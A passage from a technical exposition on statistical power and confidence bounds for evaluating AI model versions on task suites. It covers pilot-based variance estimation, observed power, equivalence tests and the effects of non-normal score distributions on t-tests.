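| 200 | 48% to 64% | 41 |

A pilot of five tasks is practically useless for this purpose because its confidence interval for power runs from just above the false-alarm rate to nearly 1. A larger estimation study lowers the number of tasks required, by a lot at first and then by less and less, because the evaluation would need 34 tasks even if σ were known to be 0.20.

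An AI developer that has already compared earlier pairs of versions on similar tasks can sometimes pool the estimates of σ from those comparisons instead of running a large new estimation study. Four comparisons on separate sets of 20 tasks would give 76 degrees of freedom and, with a pooled S of 0.20, an interval for the power from 43% to 69%. But this works only if σ is the same for all the earlier pairs and the new one, because the chi-square limits don't account for differences in σ between pairs. Here σ is the spread of the differences between two particular versions. Two versions that differ by a small adjustment may behave identically on most tasks, in which case their differences will vary much less than those between a model and its successor.

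*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to evaluating coding agents, advises evaluators to estimate the variance with the planned model, task family, prompts and apparatus, and then to add a margin, because a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance. It cites a recommendation by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer of at least 20 pilot runs. The margin needed for a small pilot can be calculated from the chi-square distribution, but this does not correct for an unrepresentative one. With 20 independent normal observations, multiplying the estimated variance by 1.39 gives an upper limit with 80% confidence, and multiplying it by 2.13 gives one with 97.5% confidence.

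### Studies that follow a significant result

An estimation study can also mislead if the target study goes ahead only when the first result was significant. This happens in drug development, and in a laboratory that reruns only its interesting findings. A small S makes t large, so first studies that reach significance tend to have smaller values of S than first studies in general. This selection, which Jiroutek and Muller call success truncation, makes the follow-up's power look too high and its required sample size too small.

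In the running example, the lower limit of the 95% interval exceeds the true power in 2.5% of all samples. Among samples that give a significant result, this share rises to about 3.6% if the true difference is 0.10, and to about 9% if there is no true difference. Jiroutek and Muller give exact corrections, which replace the ordinary chi-square distribution of V with its distribution among significant results only.

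Selection has the opposite effect when an evaluator computes power because the result was not significant. Samples with null results tend to have larger values of S, so if the true difference is 0.10, the lower limit exceeds the true power in only about 1% of these samples. The lower bound is therefore slightly too cautious, which is better than being too optimistic when someone offers a null result as reassurance.

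### How many tasks secure the power?

The limits for σ also give bounds on sample size. For an upper bound, an evaluator replaces S with the upper limit and finds the smallest n with the required power as usual. The developer's upper limit is 0.292, so 80% power with 97.5% confidence requires 69 tasks, compared with 34 using S itself. The lower limit, 0.152, gives 21. The data from the first 20 tasks are therefore compatible with a requirement from 21 to 69 tasks. Because n must be a whole number, the coverage of these bounds is not quite exact.

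Doubling the suite takes a lot of work, so statisticians have looked for compromises that need fewer tasks. Treating S as if it equaled σ is a poor compromise. Because the chi-square distribution is skewed to the right, S is more often below σ than above it, and with 20 tasks it is below σ 54% of the time. Shieh (2013), in *On using a pilot sample variance for sample size determination*, calculated the exact probability that a two-group study planned this way would reach its intended 90% power. For variance estimates with 10 to 500 degrees of freedom and standardized differences from 0.25 to 1, that probability was always between 44% and 50%. A larger pilot reduces the size of the shortfall in power but barely changes how often it occurs.

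Browne (1995), in *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination*, proposed the same remedy as Taylor and Muller did that year, which is to plan the study with a one-sided upper confidence limit for σ. His simulations indicated that the study then reaches its intended power with a probability at least equal to the confidence level. He recommended a level of 80%, according to Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*. For the developer, that means 46 tasks instead of 69.

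Steven Julious and Roger Owen set a weaker target in 2006. They asked for 80% or 90% power on average over all the values that the pilot's S might take, so that studies with too much power compensate for those with too little. The noncentral t distribution appears here in a new role. For a paired test, the requirement is

n ≥ q² S²/Δ²,

where q is the quantile of the noncentral t distribution at the desired power. Its degrees of freedom are those of the pilot, and its noncentrality parameter is the t cut-off of the planned test. The evaluator again finds n by trial and error, and for the developer the answer is 37 tasks.

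| Aim, given S = 0.20 from 20 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 80% power if σ is exactly 0.20 | 34 |
| 80% power on average over pilots | 37 |
| 80% power with 80% confidence | 46 |
| 80% power with 95% confidence | 61 |
| 80% power with 97.5% confidence | 69 |

Shieh compares the two aims in a two-group example with a difference of 5 and a variance estimated at 100 with 50 degrees of freedom. The usual calculation for 90% power gives 86 observations per group. An average power of 90% requires 90 per group, and 80% confidence that power is at least 90% requires 103. With 90 per group, the chance that the study's actual power is at least 90% is only about 58%.

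Whitehead and colleagues prefer the average because it minimises the total number of patients across a pilot and a main trial. That makes sense for an organisation that runs many trials and cares about its overall success rate, but less so for a developer who will use one evaluation to justify releasing one model. Users of that model gain nothing from the surplus power of other evaluations, so here setting a confidence level is worth the extra tasks it requires.

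The same researchers also ask how to divide a budget between the pilot and the main trial. In their example, the standardized difference is 0.25 and the main trial should have 90% power. A pilot of 24 patients leads to a main trial of 760, while a pilot of 46 leads to one of 716, which saves 22 patients in total. For a main trial with 90% power, they recommend 25 pilot patients per group when the standardized difference is 0.2, 15 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.8. These figures assume that the pilot and the main trial have the same σ.

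At least one AI benchmark has combined the two distributions in its planning. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much language models' scores vary from run to run, first used the noncentral t distribution to find the largest variance at which it could still reliably detect a meaningful difference between two configurations. It then used a one-sided chi-square test on the variance to choose the number of runs. Nine runs were enough by this calculation, and the paper collected 30. Because the units are repeated runs, the calculation applies only to performance on that fixed benchmark. The paper assumed approximately normal scores for planning only, on the grounds that each score adds up many pass/fail results.

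### Checking the coverage

Taylor and Muller tested their confidence limits in a simulation with normal data. They generated scores for two or four groups, with 4, 8 or 16 observations in each, and set the true power at 20%, 50% or 90% and the significance level at 0.01 or 0.05. For each of the 36 combinations, they drew 1,500 samples and counted how often the interval contained the true power. Nominal 95% intervals contained it 95.1% of the time, and nominal 80% intervals contained it 79.9% of the time. Since the derivation is exact, the simulation mainly shows that the formulas and the program were right.

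The simulation also included an older method, which Edward Dudewicz proposed in 1972 and A. Clark extended in a 1987 master's thesis. Its 95% intervals covered the true power only 91.4% of the time on average. With 6 degrees of freedom (two groups of four), coverage was 87.2%. Clark had proved that the error disappears in large samples, but her simulations had shown that the intervals are too optimistic in small ones.

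This result is puzzling because Taylor and Muller describe the older method as putting exact confidence limits for σ² into the power formula. Wong's version shows that this is algebraically the same as Taylor and Muller's own method, so the older method's coverage should also have been exact. In *Better Power Methods for the Univariate Approach to Repeated Measures*, a doctoral thesis that Muller supervised, Gribbin (2007) writes that Dudewicz used approximate limits for σ², which fits the numbers better.

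A likely explanation is that the limits for σ² were computed with the factor inverted, as S²χ²/ν instead of S²ν/χ². Coverage would then be 87% with 6 degrees of freedom and average 91.5% over the simulated conditions, both very close to the reported figures. Anyone who programs the bounds could easily make the same mistake. In the running example, it would change the interval from 31%–80% to 36%–87%, which is plausible enough for the error to go unnoticed.

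Exact coverage is harder to achieve when an evaluator compares three or more versions on the same tasks in a single test. Gribbin, Chi and colleagues (2013) extended the method to such designs in *Confidence regions for repeated measures ANOVA power curves based on estimated covariance*. Coverage then depends on whether the differences between every pair of versions have the same variance, a condition called sphericity. Their 95% intervals covered the true power about 95% of the time or more when sphericity held, but when it was moderately violated, coverage fell as low as 78% for two common tests with a target power of 80%, and larger samples did not fix this. With only two versions there is a single set of differences, so sphericity holds automatically and Taylor and Muller's confidence limits apply.

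### Computing the bounds

When Wong wrote in 2010, introductory textbooks generally left out the noncentral t distribution. He therefore derived an approximation that requires only the standard normal distribution function Φ and its density φ. Let c be the t cut-off and define

A = √(δ²c² + 4n(n − 1 + c²)) − δc.

Two quantities follow from A:

r = ± √( δ² − 2nδc/A − n log[4n(n − 1)/A²] )

q = ± √(n(n − 1)) · |δA² − 4ncA + 4δn(n − 1)| / ( A^(5/2) √(A + δc) )

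Both take the sign of δ√((n − 1)/n) − c, and

power ≈ Φ(r) + φ(r)(1/r − 1/q).

The quantity r measures how much worse the data would fit if the parameter had to equal c. Φ(r) alone is a rough approximation, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Including the term with q makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/n^(3/2). For the 20 tasks, the formula gives 56.4%, and the exact value is 56.5%. The evaluator gets confidence limits by entering the lower and upper limits for δ in turn. The formula breaks down when r and q are both zero, which happens close to 50% power, and the calculation needs many decimal places near that point.

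Wong also uses the approximation to plan a study. He finds that 19 observations give 90.9% power for a standardized difference of 0.8 and a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. With current software, the approximation is mostly useful as an independent check.

For designs beyond the simple t-test, *POWERLIB* (Johnson, Muller and colleagues, 2009) provides free SAS code that computes the limits of Taylor and Muller and the later extensions. The user must enter the sizes of the estimation study and the target study separately, which guards against confusing their degrees of freedom. Version 2.1 doesn't correct for studies that follow a significant result. It offers limits for an estimated difference, but Johnson and colleagues warn that using one is defensible only under very narrow conditions.

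## Exact theory: confidence bounds from the observed effect, and the case against them

To use Taylor and Muller's limits, an evaluator must choose the difference worth detecting. Many evaluators would rather estimate the difference from the data too, and ask how likely their suite was to detect the effect they observed. Suppose the developer's 20 tasks show a mean improvement of 0.10, with S = 0.20. The t statistic is 2.236, which is significant (P = 0.04). If the evaluator treats both estimates as true values, the power formula gives an observed power of 56.5%. This equals the earlier figure only because the observed difference happens to match the one the developer chose. It is also much less certain, because the observed difference, like S, has sampling error.

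### Inverting the noncentral t

A confidence interval for a mean is the estimate plus or minus a margin. No such margin exists for the noncentrality parameter δ, because the distribution of t changes shape as δ changes. Kelley (2007), in *Confidence Intervals for Standardized Effect Sizes*, describes the alternative, which is to search for the two values of δ that put the observed t at the edges of its distribution. Let G(t; δ) be the probability that the t statistic is at most t. For a 95% interval, the limits satisfy

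G(t; δ_L) = 0.975 and G(t; δ_U) = 0.025.

A t statistic at least as large as the one observed would occur in only 2.5% of samples if δ were δ_L, and one as small or smaller would occur in 2.5% of samples if δ were δ_U. William Venables described such intervals in 1975. James Steiger and Rachel Fouladi recommended them to behavioural scientists in 1997, and Geoff Cumming and Sue Finch wrote a primer on them in 2001.

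Dividing the limits by √n gives limits for d, and the power formula turns them into limits for power. For the developer's suite the results are:

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.12 | 2.24 | 4.29 |
| d | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Power | 5% | 56% | 98% |

The interval for power runs from the false-alarm rate to near certainty, so it barely narrows down the power. Its coverage is exact only when the differences are normally distributed. In R, Kelley's MBESS package searches for the noncentrality limits with `conf.limits.nct(ncp = 2.236, df = 19)`. In SAS, the function is TNONCT, and SAS's *Noncentrality parameters and confidence intervals* explains it with pictures.

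Lecoutre (2007), in *Another Look at the Confidence Intervals for the Noncentral T Distribution*, found a way to get the same limits from a single distribution, which also helps to explain their width. A new t statistic exceeds the observed t when Z + δ > t√(V/ν), where Z is standard normal and V is the chi-square variable from before. Moving Z to the other side shows that δ_L and δ_U are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of

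Z + t√(V/ν).

The second term is the same as the one that gave the limits for a chosen difference, except that t replaces δ̂. The new term, Z, is the error in the mean difference. In the example, Z has a variance of 1 and the second term has a variance of 0.13, so almost nine tenths of the total variance comes from estimating the difference. The sum is close to normal, with mean 2.207 and standard deviation 1.063, and 2.207 ± 1.96 × 1.063 reproduces the limits in the table.

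The variance of Z is 1 regardless of the number of tasks. A bigger suite narrows the interval for d, but the interval for δ is always at least about 3.9 wide, and power rises from 5% to about 98% as δ goes from 0 to 4. An evaluator therefore can't make a suite's observed power precise just by adding tasks.

The exception is a very large t. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) gives the example of a z statistic of 6, whose lower limit of about 4 still implies 98% power. The developer's suite would need a t of about 5.7, equivalent to a mean improvement of 0.25, for the lower limit on power to reach 80%. In an example from the tutorial site Real Statistics, a test on 40 scores has t = 3.66 and an estimated power of 94.7%, but the 95% interval for that power starts at 31.8%.

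The bounds are least informative after a null result. When the two-sided test is not significant, the interval for δ contains zero, where two-sided power has its minimum, α. The lower limit for power after a null result at the 5% level is therefore always 5%. If the developer had observed an improvement of 0.09 instead of 0.10, the interval for power would run from 5% to 97%.

### Observed power restates the P value

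Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, raise a more basic objection, which would stand even if the intervals were narrow. Take a one-sided test with known σ, an observed statistic z and a cut-off z_α. Then

observed power = Φ(z − z_α).

The P value also depends only on z, so each P value goes with exactly one observed power. A result exactly at the threshold has z = z_α and an observed power of one half. The two-sided t-test on 20 tasks behaves in nearly the same way:

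| P value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 77% |
| 0.001 | 96% |

With this test, every nonsignificant result has low observed power. An evaluator can therefore never report that a difference was not significant although observed power was high, and finding low observed power after a null result adds no information.

Using observed power to rank null results gets the order backwards. Suppose one suite of 20 tasks shows an improvement of 0.03 and another shows 0.09, both with S = 0.20. Neither result is significant, but the second, with a P value of 0.06, is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Its observed power is also higher, about 48% compared with about 10% for the first, so someone who trusts null results more when power is high would take the second as better evidence of no difference. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach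 paradox. They dismiss confidence intervals for such power estimates as "superfluous" because the intervals don't resolve the paradox.

### Power for a difference fixed beforehand

In Taylor and Muller's method, power is calculated for a difference chosen before the evaluation, here 0.10. Two suites with the same P value can have very different power for that difference if their values of S differ, so this power is not a restatement of the P value.

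It does not escape criticism altogether. Hoenig and Heisey list articles in 19 journals that recommend power calculations after an experiment, and the 1992 paper by Muller and Benignus is among them. They argue that the paradox also affects power for a fixed difference. Imagine two suites of 20 tasks that both show an improvement of 0.05, one with S = 0.20 and the other with S = 0.12:

| | S = 0.20 | S = 0.12 |
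|---|---|---|
| P value | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Estimated power for 0.10 | 56% | 94% |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.044 to 0.144 | −0.006 to 0.106 |

Judged by power, the second suite is better evidence that nothing changed. Judged by the P value, it is better evidence that something did.

Stating the claim precisely resolves part of the conflict. The second suite is stronger evidence against a difference of zero and also against a difference above 0.10, which is what the developer cares about. But both conclusions rest on the confidence interval, not on power, which does not depend on the observed mean.

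The problem is clearest when an evaluator uses power in a decision rule, such as declaring two versions equivalent if the test is not significant and power to detect a difference of 0.10 is high. Suppose S is 0.04 and the observed improvement is 0.02. The 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.039, so any real change is far too small to matter. But the result is significant, so the developer cannot call the versions equivalent under this rule. The more precisely a suite measures the difference, the closer to zero the observed difference must be for the versions to count as equivalent.

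Hoenig and Heisey recommend an equivalence test instead, which reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least 0.10 in one direction or the other. The developer rejects this at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. With 20 tasks and S = 0.20, that interval extends 0.077 to either side of the mean, so the observed difference must be within 0.023 of zero. If σ is 0.20, two versions with no true difference would pass only about 39% of the time. The test therefore shows that 20 tasks are too few to give the reassurance the developer wants.

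Power for a fixed difference therefore legitimately describes the suite, but it doesn't show how large the change probably was. Intervals for d do bear on that question, and they are useful even when the power limits derived from them are not. The developer's interval, 0.03 to 0.96, runs from a trivial improvement to a very large one. Kelley recommends standardized effects mainly for measures with arbitrary scales, so they suit comparisons between suites with different grading schemes. If the scores have a clear meaning, the ordinary interval for the mean difference, here 0.006 to 0.194, is easier to interpret.

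### Planning the next suite from a pilot's effect

Replication Index argues that critics of observed power apply a double standard, because many of them reject it for a finished study but let researchers plan the next study from the same estimated effect. In one published example, two groups of 52 and 74 people gave d = 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.80, which corresponds to power from 6% to 99%. An exact repeat of the study would have the same true power as the original, so an estimate too imprecise to judge the original's power is also too imprecise to plan the repeat. The argument is sound, but it supports ending the use of observed effects in planning at least as much as it supports accepting observed power.

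Liu and Yamamoto (2026) show in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* that a power estimate based on an estimated effect is biased even when the effect estimate is not. They found that 84 of 580 preregistered political science studies from 2024 based the expected effect on a pilot or an earlier study. The bias arises because the power curve bends upwards for small effects and downwards for large ones, so errors in the effect tend to raise the power estimate when true power is low and lower it when true power is high. With a pilot of 50 people, a main study of 900 and a true d of 0.25, true power is 96%, but the estimates average about 20 percentage points lower and have a standard error of about 35 points. Nobody can correct the bias without knowing which part of the curve applies.

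Required sample sizes behave even worse. They are proportional to 1/d², which explodes when the estimated d happens to fall near zero, so Liu and Yamamoto prove that the expected value of the estimate does not exist. (Their simulations seem to exaggerate the scatter, however. For a pilot of 100 people they report estimates of d from −2.42 to 2.52, although by their own formula the standard deviation should be 0.2.)

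Suppose the true d for the developer's suite is 0.5, so that 80% power requires 34 tasks. If the developer estimates d from a pilot of 20 tasks, the middle 80% of pilots will give sample sizes from about 13 to about 175 tasks. If the developer instead fixes the difference at 0.10 and estimates only σ, the range is about 21 to 47.

Following up only on promising pilots makes the recommended study sizes look misleadingly stable. By the normal formula, the recommended size for 80% power is 7.85/t² times the pilot's size, where t is the pilot's t statistic. If a team goes ahead only when t is between 1 and 2, the recommended size will always be about two to eight times the pilot's. As Liu and Yamamoto point out, the team could have worked out that range without running the pilot.

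Selection also inflates the effects that people use to plan studies. Anderson et al. (2017), in *Sample-Size Planning for More Accurate Statistical Power*, consider studies with 25 people per group that journals publish only if P is below 0.05. Every published d is then at least 0.57, and a published d of 0.6 is most consistent with a true d of about 0.16. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, describe a related problem they call follow-up bias. If teams run the recommended study only when they can afford it, most of the pilots they follow up will have overestimated the effect.

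One remedy, known as safeguard power, is to plan the new study using a lower confidence limit for the effect. Another, from Blakeley McShane and Ulf Böckenholt, shrinks the estimate just enough to give the intended power on average. Taylor and Muller proposed a third in 1996, which also corrects for selection. It calculates how likely the observed result would be under each possible noncentrality parameter, given that only significant results are published, and then takes a low percentile of the resulting distribution. Anderson et al. use "assurance" to mean the chance that the new study reaches its intended power. Using the 20th percentile is meant to give 80% assurance, and using the 5th is meant to give 95%.

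In their simulation of a design with several groups and repeated measurements, the true effect was small, and planning for 80% power with the observed effect taken at face value gave an average power of only 14%. The 5th-percentile correction raised the average to 83%, but only 61% of the new studies reached 80% power. Many of the corrected effects were zero. No sample size gives 80% power to detect a zero effect, so in those cases the procedure used a lower level of assurance.

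The price of these corrections is high when the first study is small. Even with no selection, an observed d of 0.5 from 20 tasks leads to the following requirements for 80% power:

| Confidence that power reaches 80% | Difference fixed at 0.10 | Difference estimated from the 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 tasks | about 93 tasks |
| 95% | 61 tasks | about 750 tasks |

A larger first study greatly reduces the sample size required for the follow-up. For an observed d of 0.5 from 100 pairs of scores, Anderson et al. calculate that the follow-up requires 49 pairs for 80% assurance and 79 for 95%, including the correction for selection.

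Developers of AI systems rarely have 100 spare tasks for a pilot, but anyone willing to specify what difference matters can use the left-hand column of the table. Liu and Yamamoto similarly advise researchers to calculate the smallest effect a study could reliably detect, compare it with a threshold set on practical grounds, and use the pilot only to estimate the standard deviation. They consider typical pilots large enough for that. This may be true of the survey pilots they have in mind, but a pilot of five tasks is too small.

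## Large-sample theory: what non-normal scores change

All the exact results so far assume that the differences between two versions of a model follow a normal distribution. When scores are clearly not normal, evaluators often appeal to the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores is approximately normal whatever their distribution, as long as their variance is finite. But the t statistic also contains S, and for a chosen difference the confidence bounds on power depend on S alone. Large-sample theory justifies the power formula under weak conditions, but not the bounds, which can stay wrong however many tasks the suite contains.

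### How skewness and kurtosis affect t

When there is no true difference, t approaches a standard normal distribution for any scores with finite variance. Statisticians had studied that case thoroughly but had paid little attention to the case where there is a true difference. Bentkus, Jing and colleagues (2007) studied this second case in *Limiting distributions of the non-central t-statistic and their applications to the power*.

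Let Yᵢ = (Dᵢ − Δ)/σ be the standardized difference on task i, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A task with a high Yᵢ raises the sample mean, and a task far from the mean in either direction raises S, which shrinks t. To a first approximation these two effects add up over the tasks:

T ≈ d√n + (1/√n) Σ [Yᵢ − (d/2)(Yᵢ² − 1)].

The variance of Yᵢ² is the kurtosis minus 1, and the covariance between Yᵢ and Yᵢ² is the skewness. If the fourth moment is finite, the central limit theorem applies to the sum and gives

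T ≈ d√n + σ₀Z, where σ₀² = 1 − d · skewness + d²(kurtosis − 1)/4

and Z is standard normal. For normal scores σ₀² is 1 + d²/2, or 1.125 when d = 0.5. (With 20 tasks, the exact variance of the noncentral t distribution is still somewhat larger, at 1.28.) The table gives σ₀² for some other standard shapes. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak and two exponential tails, and the exponential distribution has one long tail.

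| Shape of the differences | Skewness | Kurtosis | σ₀² at d = 0.5 | σ₀² at d = 0.25 | σ₀² at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1.8 | 1.050 | 1.013 | 1.002 |
| Normal | 0 | 3 | 1.125 | 1.031 | 1.005 |
| Laplace | 0 | 6 | 1.313 | 1.078 | 1.013 |
| Exponential, long tail in the direction of the mean difference | 2 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.820 |
| Exponential, long tail in the opposite direction | −2 | 9 | 2.500 | 1.625 | 1.220 |

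Skewness matters much more than kurtosis here, especially its direction. If a new version improves on average because a few tasks improve a great deal, a sample with many of those tasks has a high mean and a high S. These largely cancel in the ratio, so t varies little. If instead most tasks improve slightly and a few get much worse, a sample with many of the worsened tasks has a low mean and a high S. Both reduce t, so t varies a lot from sample to sample.

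A larger σ₀ lowers the power when d√n is well above the cut-off, because more samples then fall below the cut-off, and raises the power when d√n is below it. This may explain why, in some of Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi's simulations, the t-test had more power with skewed scores than with normal ones when the shift ran against the skew. For the developer's 20 tasks, d√n is 2.24 and the cut-off is 2.09, so σ₀ has little effect on the power.

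For some distributions with only two values, σ₀ is zero. Suppose a new version improves by 0.1 on 80% of tasks and by 0.4 on the other 20%, which makes d equal to 1.33. In a suite of 20 tasks, t is 5.8 if exactly four tasks improve by 0.4, 6.3 if two do, and 6.0 if six do. Any departure from the expected number of 0.4 improvements raises t, so the limiting distribution of its variation around d√n is that of a squared normal variable instead of a normal one. This variation also shrinks as tasks are added, whereas for other distributions its standard deviation settles at σ₀.

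### Infinite fourth moments

The formula for σ₀ fails if the fourth moment is infinite, as it may be for completion times and costs. Suppose the probability of a difference larger than x falls off like 1/x³. The variance is then finite, but the squared differences are so heavy-tailed that their sum never becomes approximately normal. Bentkus and colleagues show that the limiting distribution of t is then a stable law, one of a family of distributions that describe sums of variables with infinite variance.

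With such tails, the spread of t around d√n grows in proportion to the sixth root of n, so it doubles when the suite becomes 64 times as large. The distribution is also lopsided, because one extreme task can make S very large and pull t far below d√n, while nothing pushes t equally far above it.

If even the variance is infinite, σ and d do not exist, and t grows more slowly than √n. When tail probabilities fall off like 1/x^1.5, for example, t grows like the cube root of n. Multiplying the number of tasks by 1,000 then multiplies t by about 10, compared with 32 when the variance is finite.

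### Why the power formula still works in large suites

Normal-theory power becomes accurate as the suite grows, even though σ₀ depends on skewness and kurtosis at any fixed d. If d stays fixed, power approaches 100%, and the spread of t no longer matters. If power instead stays at, say, 80% as an evaluator adds tasks, the evaluator must be looking for smaller and smaller differences, because δ = d√n stays constant and d shrinks like 1/√n. Both extra terms in σ₀² contain d, so σ₀² tends to 1, as the columns of the table show from left to right.

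This argument even works when the fourth moment is infinite. With d = δ/√n, the part of t that comes from the error in S is

−(δ/2) × the average of (Yᵢ² − 1).

By the law of large numbers, this average tends to zero if the variance is finite. Bentkus and colleagues conclude that for any scores with finite variance, the power of a one-sided test at a fixed significance level tends to

Φ(δ − z),

where z is the normal cut-off, 1.645 for a 5% test. This is the same limit as for normal scores.

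When scores are skewed, the error in the power shrinks like 1/√n, which is slower than the 1/n rate for symmetric distributions. For d = 0.1, the normal formula requires 785 tasks for 80% power. If the differences are exponentially distributed, a first-order correction for skewness changes the power of a suite of this size by about 1.5 percentage points, up or down depending on the direction of the tail. Simulation is needed to determine how large the errors are in suites of 10 to 40 tasks.

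The argument also requires the significance level to stay fixed as the suite grows. An evaluator who tests hundreds of risk categories may use a much stricter level for each one to limit total false alarms. Bentkus and colleagues show that if the level instead tends to zero as the suite grows, power can depend on skewness, kurtosis and stable laws.

*Tail approximations for the Student t-, F-, and Welch statistics* (Zholud, 2014) studies very strict significance levels in small samples, because some laboratories run thousands of tests with only two to five measurements each. For five measurements from a uniform distribution centred on zero, the paper's formula gives about nine times as many false alarms at extreme levels as the t distribution predicts. So even a distribution without heavy tails can seriously distort a test at a strict enough significance level.

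### Srivastava's reassurance

Researchers trusted the power formula long before this theory was developed. Srivastava (1958) calculated the power of the t-test for populations described by an Edgeworth series, which multiplies the normal density by correction terms for skewness and kurtosis. S. G. Ghurye had earlier corrected the power only for skewness. Srivastava concluded that the power was "not seriously invalidated" even for considerably non-normal populations.

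Bentkus and colleagues quote this conclusion and call it questionable because its assumptions are so restrictive. Srivastava's own description of the method supports this criticism. The series ignores higher-order terms, so it covers only what he called moderately non-normal populations, and if the kurtosis is too high, the supposed density becomes negative in the tails. The kurtosis must be roughly between 3 and 5.4 to avoid this. The Laplace distribution, with a kurtosis of 6, is outside that range, and the exponential distribution is far outside it.

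The later theory still supports a version of his conclusion, and for a much wider class of distributions, since it requires only a finite variance. But it describes only the limit as the number of tasks grows. It gives no number of tasks above which an evaluator can rely on the formula, and no single number would work for all distributions.

### No suite is large enough for every distribution

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no test of a mean can both control false alarms and have useful power without some restriction on the scores. Their result applies to any class of distributions that covers every possible mean and contains every mixture of its members, such as the class of all distributions with finite variance. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution in the class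 with a mean of zero, its power is at most α against every alternative in the class.

The proof uses rare, extreme scores. Suppose two versions of an agent take the same time on average over ordinary tasks, but on one task in 1,000 the new version takes 100 hours longer. The true mean difference is then 0.1 hours. A suite of 20 tasks has a 98% chance of containing no such task, in which case it looks exactly like a suite drawn from a population with no difference. As the slow tasks become rarer and proportionally slower, the mean difference stays the same but the chance that the suite includes one tends to zero. The slow tasks also make σ very large, but the evaluator's S does not reflect this unless the suite includes one.

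Completion times cannot be negative, but this helps only partly. Chen (2023) shows in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that no useful upper confidence bound exists for the mean of a non-negative variable without further restrictions. An evaluator therefore cannot guarantee an upper bound on an agent's average completion time from a sample of times alone.

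The theorem does not apply if every score lies between 0 and 1, because a known range limits how much a rare task can change the mean. Some valid tests for such scores have real power, but the t-test is not one of them. *On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) shows that neither the normal nor the Student approximation holds uniformly for bounded distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. For any one-sided cut-off and any large sample size, some distribution in this class has a tail probability that differs from the approximation by at least about a quarter of its value.

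Novak's counterexample is a variable with two values, one of them rare. In a safety evaluation, for example, a new version could improve by 0.05 on 95% of tasks and get worse by 0.95 on the other 5%, so that its mean change is zero. A suite of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of the tasks that got worse. All 20 differences are then 0.05, so S is zero and t is infinite. A test that should report a false improvement in 2.5% of samples therefore does so in at least 36%.

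The same thing can happen when the new version is worse. If it gets worse by 0.95 on 10% of tasks and improves by 0.05 on the rest, its mean score falls by 0.05. About 12% of suites contain none of the tasks that got worse and show a "significant" improvement. If the score changes were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 0.4% of suites would show a significant improvement.

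If 5% of tasks are bad, as in the original example, a suite of 2,000 would contain about 100 of them, and the normal approximation would be good. But the approximation would be poor again if the bad tasks made up one in 2,000 instead of one in 20 and were correspondingly worse relative to the typical improvement. Novak quotes Lehmann's textbook, which describes power values based on normality as asymptotically valid for all distributions with finite variance. That is true for each distribution taken separately, but it doesn't imply that some fixed number of tasks is enough for all of them.

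Novak proposes that testers check the approximation before they use it. The check uses an upper limit on its error,

(6.4 · E|Y|³ + 2 · E|Y|)/√n,

where E denotes the mean and the tester estimates both means from the data. A tester might accept the normal approximation if this limit is below 0.01. Even for perfectly normal scores, however, the limit is 11.8/√n. It is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for suites of fewer than 140 tasks, and it falls to 0.01 only at about 1.4 million tasks. The actual error for normal scores is far smaller, so the check is much too strict to help with small evaluations. It does show how far general theory is from certifying a suite of 20 tasks.

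### Why the bounds are more fragile than the power figure

Taylor and Muller's limits for a chosen difference require (n − 1)S²/σ² to have a chi-square distribution. For normal scores, the variance of S² is then 2σ⁴/(n − 1). For any scores with a finite fourth moment, it is

Var(S²) = σ⁴ [ (kurtosis − 3)/n + 2/(n − 1) ].

The extra term shrinks at the same rate as the original one, so adding tasks never makes it negligible by comparison. In large suites, the true variance of S² is (kurtosis − 1)/2 times what the chi-square distribution implies. The ratio is 2.5 for Laplace differences and 4 for exponential ones.

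It may seem odd that the power formula tolerates an error that ruins the bounds, since both involve S. To a first approximation, the estimated noncentrality parameter is

δ̂ ≈ δ − (δ/2) × the average of (Yᵢ² − 1).

The same error term appeared in t, but there it was added to the sampling error of the mean, which has a standard deviation of 1, and it became negligible as the suite grew. In δ̂ it is the only error, and the confidence limits serve only to measure it. Adding tasks narrows the limits, but if the kurtosis is above 3, they are always too narrow by the same factor.

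Boos and Brownie (2004), in *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion*, attribute the contrast to standardization. A t-test divides the mean by a standard error estimated from the data, so it adapts to the actual spread of the scores. The usual methods for variances don't estimate how much S² varies from the data, but assume the variation it would have under a normal distribution. They report that in large samples with a kurtosis of 5, a one-sided test of two variances at the 5% level gives false alarms 12.2% of the time, and a test of five variances 31.5% of the time.

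In 1953, the statistician George Box showed that tests on variances are extremely sensitive to non-normality and tests on means much less so. His paper introduced the word "robust" for methods that tolerate violations of their assumptions. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Box recalls an earlier summer job at Imperial Chemical Industries, where a laboratory flexed samples of rubber and plastic until they broke. He doubted that breaking strength was normally distributed, because it depends on the weakest link, and plots of past data confirmed that it was not. Box also objected to checking for equal variances before comparing means, which he likened to sending out a rowing boat to see whether the sea is calm enough for an ocean liner.

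For confidence intervals, the size of the problem follows from the variance ratio. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval for σ covers the true value with probability

P( |Z| < 1.96 √(2/(kurtosis − 1)) ).

The table gives this limit and the corresponding limit for a one-sided 95% bound. The last row is the example in which one task in 20 gets much worse.

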